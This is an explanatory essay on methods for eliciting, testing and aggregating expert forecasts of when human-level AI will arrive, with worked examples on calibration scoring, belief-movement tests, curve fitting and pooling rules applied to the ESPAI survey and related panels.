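The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a protocol developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley for small groups of experts. The experts first read a summary of the evidence and practise on an example. Each expert then privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group, which discusses why the curves differ. The experts then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to that distribution, tells the experts what it implies about values they did not give, and lets them revise.

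SHELF has no headline hit rate comparable to the ones above, partly because organisations use it for quantities they can't measure. Its steps are based on research into the errors people make, but that research doesn't show how well the whole procedure works. Discussion by itself doesn't necessarily widen ranges. The 20 software professionals who underestimated one project also discussed it in five teams of four. Two of the five team ranges included the actual effort, compared with two of the 20 individual ranges. The team ranges were no wider, but they did better because their central estimates were higher. Unlike SHELF groups, these teams had no facilitator and no curves to look at. A SHELF workshop commonly takes a day to cover a few quantities, and every expert has to attend.

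Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, accepts that some experts will be overconfident and gives them less weight. Each expert gives percentiles for the quantity of interest and also for ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For 10%, 50% and 90%, the percentiles divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the true answers. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the observed shares and N for the number of test questions, the analyst computes

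2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the calibration score.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, the truth falls below her 10–90 range three times, above it three times, and seven times in each of the two middle parts (10–50 and 50–90). Her score is about 0.77. For the second, the truth falls five times in each of the four parts, so half of his 10–90 ranges miss, and his score is about 0.03. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, which prevents anyone from getting a high weight by giving ranges like "1 to 1,000 years". If the two experts' ranges are equally informative, her forecast gets about 25 times the weight of his. Analysts usually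 give no weight to experts who score below some threshold.

Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi (2021) examined the answers of about 530 experts to 580 test questions. They compared several ways of producing a single prediction against the plain average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved the predictions by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain thus came from using whole distributions, which needs no test questions. Performance weighting adds considerable work, because with 20 test questions an expert must supply 60 percentiles before forecasting anything of interest, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes a question.

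*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* found that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a study by Terry Connolly and Doug Dean in which attention to minimum and maximum values raised the hit rate of student programmers' 98% ranges from about 60% to about 70%. Even then, the ranges missed about 15 times as often as they should have.

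### What AI researchers see on the form

ESPAI respondents fill in three text boxes without practice questions or any warning that the ranges people give tend to be too narrow. They don't see the curve that analysts later fit to their answers, so they can't object to it.

Ana might well object to the smooth curve that matches her three answers, because it gives only a 0.6% chance that HLMI takes more than 100 years. She gave a 10% chance that it takes more than 50 years, and she may have been thinking of a very long delay. The organisers could use a web page to draw the curve as soon as she typed her dates, and ask her there whether she accepts the 0.6% figure. This would take perhaps a minute and borrows the part of SHELF that takes the least effort. Seeing the curve might give her too much faith in it, even though she didn't choose it, so the organisers should show it to a random half of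 the respondents and compare the two groups' answers.

The usual defence of the short form is that it can reach thousands of people. Ten experts in a workshop are a small sample, and whoever selects them can influence the result. Individual ESPAI answers about the chance of HLMI within 20 years have a standard deviation of roughly 34 points, so the average of ten answers has a standard error of about 11 points, against about 1 point for the average of 850. If a workshop removed every shared bias but left the experts as divided as the survey's respondents, its average would typically be more accurate than the survey's only if the survey's bias were larger than about 11 points.

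A bias of that size is quite possible. The two formats differ by 20 points for year 20, so at least one of them is off by 10 points or more, and surveying more people wouldn't reduce that error.

Pooling can also correct ranges that are too narrow, which is the idea behind *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. When forecasters disagree about the median, the average of their curves is wider than the typical individual curve. If the curves are normal and each has a standard deviation 60% of the correct size, the pooled curve has the correct standard deviation when the standard deviation of the medians is 80% of that size, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. But forecasters may disagree by more or less than this, and pooling doesn't correct an assumption they all share.

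The organisers could combine the survey with the long procedure by putting the short question to everyone and a 40-minute version to 100 respondents chosen at random. The average for that smaller group would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, small enough to reveal a bias of 10 points in the short form. The main risk is that busy researchers would drop out of the long version, and those who stayed might differ from the rest.

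### Test questions for a distant date

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real one, but no event closely resembling HLMI has a known date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. The organisers could ask for next year's best score on a benchmark, or for the size of a model that its developer will soon disclose. Someone who is well calibrated on these questions may still be badly calibrated about 2060, because short-term questions mostly test whether she follows current trends, while the date of HLMI depends on whether those trends last. Asking about past milestones doesn't solve the problem either, since researchers already know roughly when they happened.

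The early end of a forecast range can be tested sooner than the late end. If a well-calibrated researcher gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates for 20 milestones, about two of them should arrive before her 10% dates. Organisers can check this within a few years if those dates are near, but they may have to wait decades to learn whether her 90% dates were late enough. A single advance in AI could also bring ten of the milestones forward at once, in which case her 20 ranges would provide far fewer than 20 independent tests.

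## What happens when the same people are asked again

In 2019, 49 AI researchers who had answered ESPAI's HLMI question three years earlier answered it again in the same format. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. People may change a forecast because they have learnt something new, because they have thought about the question for longer, or because their answers contain random noise. Only noise is a reason to trust the forecast less, since a researcher who changed their date over ten eventful years would be easier to trust than one who kept it.

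The time between surveys complicates the comparison. Suppose Ana, who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, learns nothing for three years except that HLMI hasn't arrived. She had given those three years a 4% probability, and ruling them out moves her median from year 20 to about year 21, which is now 18 years away. If she answers "20 years" again, she has moved her date three years later, perhaps without noticing.

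### How much a coherent forecaster should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a test for probability forecasts that doesn't require anyone to judge which news deserved a reaction. It relies on the fact that a coherent forecaster can't predict the direction of her next revision. If she says 30% today but expects to say 40% on average next month, she should already say 40%.

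The test compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when her probability p is 50% and zero when she is certain. If she goes from p to q, her movement minus the fall in her uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero. A coherent forecaster's expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, however many times she revises her forecast.

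Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25% and the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, which is a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16.

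Suppose someone's probability of HLMI by 2040 rises from 30% to 50% and falls back to 30%, twice. Each change of 20 points adds 0.04 to her total movement, which comes to 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen.

This is still only weak evidence against her. Anyone who starts at 30% and keeps forecasting until the answer is known should expect a total movement of 0.21, which is more than her forecasts have moved so far. The 2019 working version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper gives a cautious upper limit that a coherent forecaster will exceed less than 5% of the time. She would need about 62 swings of 20 points to exceed that limit.

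Many such paths are much stronger evidence than one. Augenblick and Rabin recommend averaging over forecasts only once their total movement reaches 3, which would take 19 paths like hers. The paths would also have to be fairly independent, which they wouldn't be if the 19 people were reacting to the same headlines.

Too little movement in a forecast is harder to detect. Each uneventful month slightly lowers the chance of HLMI by 2040, and the squares of many tiny steps add up to almost nothing, even if the steps take a forecaster from 50% to zero. Someone who has never heard an important piece of news can also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that a person's forecasts are accurate.

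Noise, by contrast, causes excess movement. If each stated probability is her real one plus a random error with standard deviation σ, each revision adds 2σ² to the movement on average. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds 0.005, and one of 10 points adds 0.02. For noise alone to explain the path between 30% and 50%, the standard deviation would have to be about 14 points.

The test can't separate the effects of news from those of further thought, because a coherent person can't predict how either will change her forecast. Asking twice in quick succession helps, since hardly any news arrives in between.

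It also doesn't work directly on dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much they swing, can be likely for some coherent forecaster if nobody knows how uncertain she was. Analysts of a survey like ESPAI would have to turn each person's three answers into a probability for one calendar year, such as 2050, and then follow that probability over time.

### Excess movement in a forecasting tournament

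The largest test of individuals uses data from a tournament held from 2011 to 2014, in which 3,408 volunteers made 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. About a sixth of the movement was therefore more than one would expect from people who were learning.

Random errors averaging about 8 points, or about 13 points for forecasts near 50%, would produce this surplus. Augenblick and Rabin consider errors of that size too large to be slips in reporting. They also found that excess movement is partly a personal trait. The correlation between a forecaster's excess in the first and second halves of a year was 0.23, rising to 0.71 among people who forecast more often than average.

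Some of the surplus may come from overreaction to minor news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI researchers do the same, they will change their dates too much after an ordinary model release and too little after a breakthrough. This is only an analogy, because the tournament's questions had answers within a few years at most, and HLMI forecasters get no such feedback.

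### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them gave HLMI answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 27 | 17, 47 and 97 | 20, 40 and 100 |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 22 | 2%, 10% and 22% | 1%, 4% and 10% |

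The forecasts moved in opposite directions in the two formats. Among the 27 people who named years, the median 50% date moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though the end of that period had moved from 2056 to 2059, which should have raised the figure slightly.

Zhang and colleagues tested each group separately and found no sign of change among those who named years (p = 0.86) but some among those who gave probabilities (p = 0.03). The 14-year shift in the combined date therefore seems to come mainly from the 22 people who gave probabilities. Both groups had access to the same news, so news doesn't obviously explain a change in only one of them. But with groups this small, one low p-value out of two could be chance, and the shift in the combined curve wasn't statistically significant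 (p of about 0.1).

Some individuals changed their answers far more than the medians suggest. Among the people who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125, so at least one person shortened it by more than 300 years. The mean for a 90% chance fell from about 11,300 years to 625, so at least one person shortened that wait by more than 10,000 years. The extremely long first answers probably meant something like "never" or "no idea", so people who replaced them with ordinary numbers may not have changed their minds about AI very much.

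Zhang and colleagues also found no significant average change within individuals. An average change near zero could mean that everyone kept the same forecast, or that half the group moved theirs ten years earlier and the other half ten years later. The test for change can't distinguish between these possibilities with only two answers per person.

The same panel also forecast narrower milestones. When asked for years, they gave later dates in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). But the 2019 question was about when a milestone would be publicly achieved instead of when it would be feasible, so even people who hadn't changed their minds should have given somewhat later dates.

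A group's combined forecast can also be a poor guide to how its members respond to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual forecasters of economic and financial variables typically overreact to news, while the consensus underreacts. These can both be true if forecasters see different news. Each overreacts to what she has seen, but most of the others haven't seen it yet, so the average barely moves. The headline year could therefore change slowly from survey to survey even if individual forecasts change a lot.

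### Nine months between answers

LEAP has more people and a shorter gap between surveys, but its repeated question was about how important AI will be by 2040, not about a date. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists gave probabilities for levels on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

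The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The average for members of the public on the panel rose by only 0.07. Since the question was the same both times, its wording can't explain these increases, and news about AI is a reasonable explanation.

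News explains the larger individual changes less well. Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% (about 40) went up by more than a level, and 11% (about 29) went down by more than a level. Chance could easily produce that split between increases and decreases. If everyone had reacted to the same developments in the same way, few people should have moved down that far while the average went up.

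Those 29 people may have had a reason for their answers, since someone who had expected even faster progress could reasonably have been disappointed by the same nine months. But random error could also explain all the large changes. If nobody had changed their mind and each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels, about a quarter of the panel would still have moved by more than one level.

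One level is also a large difference on this scale, because it separates credit cards from electricity. A panelist who first compares AI's impact to that of internet payment systems and later says it will be nearly as big as that of electric power can still count as stable.

### Four months of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was designed to make people think further about their forecasts. Over four months, its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. One question was when an AI system would pass a demanding set of tests that included a two-hour Turing test.

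Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that during the tournament the standard deviation of people's median dates fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On a second question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts.

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person's new answer could account for either increase. The result for superforecasters is more reliable because it is based on about 30 people, but the reason they converged is less clear. They may have learnt from each other's arguments, since averaging over more information should bring forecasts together, or they may have deferred to the majority. For distant questions, the organisers also gave them a reason to converge by using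 reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

Discussion did not lead the superforecasters and the AI experts to agree. After four months with access to much the same arguments, the superforecasters had a median date of 2060 and the experts had one of 2046. Further thought can evidently narrow the differences among people with similar habits and still leave a 14-year gap between two groups.

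### Revisions on a forecasting platform

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, the date for "weakly general AI" has moved in both directions. According to Hadshar, the median was 2028 in October 2022. The forecast moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, and after almost four years of rapid progress in AI it was back in 2028, at 23 August on Metaculus's list of questions.

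In October 2022, the median forecast on the site's harder question, about the first "general AI system", was 2040. In July 2026, it was October 2032. The crowd now expects about four years between the two systems instead of about twelve. This pattern suggests more than random noise, which would be unlikely to move one date by eight years and return the other to where it started.

But the group behind a platform's median changes as people join and leave, and many never return to update their numbers. The median can move without anyone changing their mind, so it is weak evidence of how stable individual forecasts are.

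### What a second guess adds

Researchers can test the effect of further thought alone by asking people the same question again before there is any news. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Half of them then had to guess again immediately, without warning, and the other half guessed again three weeks later.

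People's second guesses were less accurate than their first, but the average of the two was more accurate than the first alone. When people guessed again immediately, averaging improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding a second person's guess would have. When they guessed again after three weeks, it improved accuracy about a third as much.

Averaging works because part of the error differs between the two guesses and partly cancels out. If both guesses have an expected squared error E, and r measures how strongly the errors agree (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated), the expected squared error of the average is

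E(1 + r)/2

When the errors in a researcher's two guesses have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the guesses removes 5% of the squared error, and with a correlation of 0.5 it removes 25%. Averaging doesn't remove an error that both guesses share. If the form's wording leads a researcher to name a date 15 years too early both times, her average will also be 15 years too early.

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. Their participants estimated the dates of historical events. Some then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why it might be, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for these people than for those who simply answered again, though averaging with another person's estimate helped even more.

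An AI survey could do the same by asking for the 50% date at the beginning and again at the end. Researchers might gain more from this than the participants in either experiment, because they know many relevant facts that they won't all recall in a minute. Nobody can measure the gain for HLMI yet, but the difference between the two answers would show how much a person's date varies without any news.

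### A noisy report or a belief made on the spot

This variation may arise because researchers have fairly stable beliefs about HLMI but report them with some random error. Or they may have no belief about the 50% date until they are asked for one, and then put together an answer from whatever comes to mind.

In Alexander Kruel's interviews, Brandon Rohrer, a robotics researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, called his answers "wild-ass guesses" and wrote that he had no "defensible or scientific answer" to any of the questions. He gave 2032, 2052 and 2072 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates, spacing them 20 years apart. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, answered 20, 100 and 200 years without comment. Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, refused to name any dates because he considered the idea of a human level of intelligence meaningless. An anonymous expert said he would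 have to write "a little essay" to express what he really believed.

This evidence comes from a few people more than a decade ago, and someone who calls her forecast a guess may still be basing it on a stable view. But a stable view about the pace of AI should also affect her other answers. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues checked whether respondents who expected narrow milestones early also expected human-level AI early, and found no significant correlation. Each person forecast only three milestones, so noise could have hidden a weak correlation, but a strong one would probably have been visible.

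Respondents to the survey that followed the XPT estimated the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% above its previous peak. They also estimated the probability of such a year by 2100, in a question that didn't mention AI. The experts' median was higher for the earlier date, at 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. The medians were 15% and 5% among experts who specialised in AI, and 3.8% and 3% even among the superforecasters.

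If everyone's answers had been coherent, the median for 2100 could not have been below the median for 2070. At least some people must therefore have given a higher probability to the event with the earlier deadline. Random error would not produce a higher median for the earlier date in all three groups. The most likely reason is that the phrase "transformative AI" made people think of ways growth could explode, and the plain question about growth did not.

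Most answers don't change much when people are asked again, which suggests that their beliefs are stable. Three-quarters of the LEAP panelists stayed within a level, and the recontacted researchers who named years gave nearly the same medians three years later. But people can give stable answers without having a stable belief. Someone who replies "40 years" whenever the event seems far off will look consistent in every survey, even though the date she implies moves a year later every year.

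Vul and Pashler's experiment also fits the second reading. If people had a fixed belief and added a fresh random error each time, averaging their two guesses should help as much when the second comes a minute later as when it comes three weeks later. It helped more after three weeks, as it would if people build each answer from what they happen to remember at the time. However, people who guess again immediately still remember their first guess and may stay near it, which would produce the same result.

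The movement test can't distinguish between the two readings, because both produce excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin similarly write that large random fluctuations may be real changes in a person's beliefs, not just measurement errors.

Independent random errors cancel out when thousands of people answer, so they have little effect on a survey's headline year. But when people construct their beliefs from the same form, they share errors that don't cancel out. The 17-year gap between ESPAI's two formats is too large to come from independent errors. It could come from stable beliefs that one format distorts for everyone, so it doesn't prove that people had no belief beforehand. But together with the answers about economic growth, it makes it more likely that people form their beliefs about events decades away while answering the survey.

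ESPAI could test this by asking a few hundred respondents again a month after the survey, using the other format. Most would have forgotten their exact numbers by then. If they have stable beliefs that the format distorts, the people who named the earliest dates should also give the highest probabilities, even if the group's median changes. If they form their beliefs on the spot, their rank in the first survey should barely predict their rank in the second. A control group that gets the original format again would show how much the ranking changes without the switch.

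## Reanalyses that turn three answers into one curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three numbers. In the 2023 round, the analysts turned about 1,700 such sets of answers into a single year for HLMI, 2047. They clean the answers, fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves. Some of their choices in doing this hardly affect the result, while others move it by decades.

### Cleaning the answers

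In 2023 the 2,752 people who forecast milestones gave 17,793 sets of answers. Grace and colleagues list the filters that removed roughly 1,350 of these sets, or about 8%. Most of the removed sets were incomplete or had probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative forecast. Grace and colleagues also corrected some entries, such as changing "2033" to 10 when the question asked for a number of years.

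About 200 people gave falling probabilities, and some of them had probably misread the boxes as separate periods and split 100% among them. The analysts therefore also removed answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Some misreadings will have passed this filter. For example, if a respondent meant 20% in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% after that, she would type 20, 30 and 50, and the analysts would record a 30% chance by year 20 instead of 50%. This mistake makes fixed-years forecasts look later than they are, which may explain a little of the gap between the formats.

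Respondents had no box for "never", but some wrote it anyway. In 2023 the analysts replaced "never", "infinity" and similar entries with 100,000,000 years. This probably explains the mean 90% date for HLMI of about 457,000 years. Four such entries among the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities half are enough to produce that mean.

If so, only about 0.5% of that half wrote "never" for the 90% date, while 16.5% ticked Müller and Bostrom's "never" box for an easier milestone. Some ESPAI respondents who doubted that HLMI would ever come may have left the last box blank, in which case the analysts removed their whole answer as incomplete.

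### Two parameters and three answers

A lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so once it matches two of a respondent's answers, the third may not fit. Ana, the invented forecaster, answered 5, 20 and 50 years, so her 90% date is 2.5 times as far away as her median. A lognormal curve is symmetrical in ratios, so one that matches those two answers puts the 10% date at 20 divided by 2.5, or 8 years, instead of 5. A lognormal curve through her first two answers puts the 90% date at 80 years instead of 50.

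ESPAI's analysts use a gamma curve, which also has two parameters. Its density at time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where the shape k controls how lopsided the curve is and the scale θ stretches it in time. Ana's smooth curve is a gamma curve, and it happens to fit all three of her answers closely.

A gamma curve fits other respondents' answers less well. Suppose one answers 10, 20 and 150 years because she thinks HLMI will come either soon or after a very long delay. A gamma curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150, where she put 90%.

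### How to score a bad fit

When no curve in the family passes through all three points, the analysts need a rule for choosing the least bad one. According to Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, earlier analyses minimised the squared error

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability at each of her three points and qᵢ is the curve's. For the respondent who answered 10, 20 and 150, the curve through the first two points has a squared error of only 0.01, because 100% is just ten points above 90%. Any curve that comes much closer to her last answer has to miss one of the others by more, so the squared-error fit keeps the first two and gives up the third.

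Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data. When the gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, it often matched two closely and missed the other badly. In his examples, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, which leaves a one in ten chance of a longer wait. The fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, which leaves about one in 7,000. He estimates that more than 15% of the squared-error fits are extremely poor.

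He recommends the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Squared error penalizes a move from 90% to 99.98% no more than a move from 50% to 60%, whereas log loss penalizes the first move about 26 times as much as the second. The larger penalty seems right for a survey that asks about the tails, since someone planning for a late arrival cares a great deal whether its chance is 10% or 0.02%.

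The log loss makes the misses less extreme, but a two-parameter curve still can't pass through three arbitrary points. Adamczewski therefore also used what he calls flexible distributions, which interpolate smoothly between the answers and match all of them. He has published the fitted curves, but the method is his own and its details are proprietary. He sees no strong reason to impose the gamma family and notes that the earlier analysts never gave one. However, matching the answers exactly means taking a hasty "50 years" at face value, and the analyst still has to invent the shape of the curve between the answers.

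The choice of curve and scoring rule made almost no difference to the survey's combined forecast. Adamczewski also tried other standard families of curves, such as the Weibull, and got the same result. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small when some of the errors lean in one direction.

If 15% of the curves are ten points too high at some year and the rest are right, the average is only 1.5 points too high. The combined HLMI curve climbs from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or almost two points a year, so an error of 1.5 points moves the date by less than a year. The curve then takes 63 years to climb from 50% to 80%, and the same error there would move the date by about three years. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the headline year, but it matters a lot for studying individual forecasters.

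Reporting the raw answers would avoid curve fitting, but no two rounds of the survey ask about the same calendar years, because each asks about 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years from its own date. The HLMI and FAOL questions also differ in their longest horizon, which is 40 years for one and 50 for the other. Grace and colleagues say this difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency.

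### A shortcut without a curve

Engineers and petroleum geologists who need only a mean and a standard deviation often skip the curve. They treat the 10%, 50% and 90% values as if these were the only possible outcomes and give them weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. For Ana, the mean is

0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 24.5 years

The variance uses the same weights on the squared distances from 24.5:

0.3 × 19.5² + 0.4 × 4.5² + 0.3 × 25.5² ≈ 317

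The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 18 years. Ana's gamma curve has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of just under 20, so the shortcut works well.

The shortcut does badly when the tail is long. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs follow a lognormal curve with answers of 2, 20 and 200 years. The true mean is about 100 years and the true standard deviation about 495, but the shortcut gives 69 and 86. It uses only three outcomes, none beyond year 200, so it misses the waits of many centuries that produce most of the variance. AI dates often have such tails, so the shortcut suits a forecast of next year's benchmark scores better than a forecast of HLMI.

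### Combining two forecasters

Suppose a second invented forecaster, Ben, answers 20, 80 and 200 years. Each of his dates is four times as far away as Ana's, and his curve is hers stretched fourfold. An analyst can combine the two curves vertically, by averaging their probabilities at each year, or horizontally, by averaging their years at each probability.

At year 20, Ana's probability is 50% and Ben's is 10%, so the vertical average is 30%. The horizontal average of their 50% dates, years 20 and 80, is year 50. The analyst could also convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, the square root of the product. At year 20, Ana's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9. The square root of 1 × 1/9 is 1/3, and odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%.

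| Forecast | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 80 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 98% | year 20 |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | year 80 |
| Average of probabilities | 30% | 74% | about year 37 |
| Average of years | 18% | 72% | year 50 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 88% | about year 37 |

The last three rows use the same two people's forecasts, but the 50% date moves by 13 years. The two rules that work on probabilities give the same 50% date, as they always do with two people, but the geometric mean gives a more confident forecast towards the ends of the curve.

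ESPAI averages respondents' probabilities. The result is the forecast of someone who believes that one respondent is right and that each is equally likely to be the one.

### Why the average year explodes

A third forecaster, Cleo, answers 100 years, 1,000 years and "never", which the analysts record as 100,000,000 years. Her answers raise the average 50% date to 367 years and the average 90% date to more than 33 million years. The other two forecasters gave 90% dates within two centuries, but their answers barely affect that average.

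Cleo affects the average of probabilities much less, because her probability for any year can't fall below zero, however late her dates are. At year 80 her probability is between 0% and 10%, so the average of the three is between 49% and 53%. In a group of 875 people, one entry of 100,000,000 adds about 114,000 years to the average date, but the same person can lower the average probability for any year by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

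Averaging the logarithms of the years would reduce the effect of such outliers. For Ana and Ben alone, it gives a 50% date of year 40. But the result would still depend on the arbitrary number that stands for "never", and Adamczewski ran into numerical problems when he considered this method for the fitted curves.

### Medians and odds in the survey data

The median solves the problem of outliers more simply. The median of the three 50% dates is Ben's, year 80, and it would stay there even if Cleo answered a billion years. The median probability for year 80 is also Ben's, 50%. Adamczewski chose the median partly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst works with years or with probabilities. He suspected that this is a theorem but hadn't proved it.

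It does hold for an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily. With an even number it can fail, because the usual median is halfway between the two middle values. For example, Ana and Ben alone have a median date of year 50, but their median probability reaches 50% at about year 37. In a survey of hundreds of people the two middle values are usually close together, so the exception makes little practical difference.

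The median also has a drawback, since it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. Suppose seven people in ten give a milestone a 5% chance by some year and the other three give it 90%. The mean is then about 31% and the median is 5%. If, for a year two decades later, three people give it 5% and seven give it 90%, the mean is about 65% and the median is 90%. The median curve therefore starts lower, ends higher and looks more confident. Adamczewski found this for all six milestones he compared (HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations). He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

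He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers favour because it gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This is an advantage only if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure.

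The geometric mean of odds fails for ESPAI because many respondents type 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer can't tell the difference. A single zero makes the combined odds zero, however many people disagree. One remedy is to raise every probability below some floor to that floor, and lower every probability above a matching ceiling to that ceiling. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average of probabilities behaves roughly like the geometric version with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers such limits extreme, because the survey asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. The answer depends heavily on the limits, so he doesn't use this method for his headline result.

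### One date for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses interpolated curves and the median, and it also combines the HLMI answers with the FAOL answers. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give each question half the weight. Without that step HLMI would have had about 69% of it. His table sets the combined forecast beside curves made by the original method:

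| Curve from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% year for FAOL in this table is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

The combined 80% year, 2103, is earlier than the 80% year of either original curve. This must be mainly because of the median, not because the two questions were combined. In 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve at 50%, so their plain average is 65%, but the combined curve has already passed 80%. The interpolated curves change very little, so they can't account for most of that gap of at least 15 points. Someone who accepts the case for a single date but prefers averaged probabilities would get a much later 80% year than 2103.

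Adamczewski's main argument for combining the two questions is that most readers will remember only one number, and will pick the one they like if the organisers don't supply it. He checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results that cited the 2024 preprint of the survey report. Of the seven that gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Two of the HLMI-only articles are about the economics of existential risk, where a date in the next century would presumably matter a great deal.

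Seven articles are a very small sample, and on their own they are compatible with a true HLMI-only share as low as about 42%. But other accounts of the survey follow the same pattern. VentureBeat based its headline on the 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks and gave the date for occupations lower down. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports 2047 as the survey's finding and mentions full automation only among the limitations of surveys. The survey team's own summary was more balanced. In AI Impacts' words, the expected time to human-level performance had dropped "1-5 decades" since 2022, a range that covers both questions.

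The published HLMI curve already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although they are 17 years apart at the 50% level. Adamczewski also argues that, to be consistent, an analyst who refuses to combine answers that differ so much should publish these two sets separately.

But the two formats concern the same event, while respondents may think of tasks and occupations as different events. If so, 2073 is a forecast of neither. The date also results largely from weighting the two versions of the question equally. If the organisers added a third version, such as one about all computer-based jobs, the combined date would move even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence in this step.

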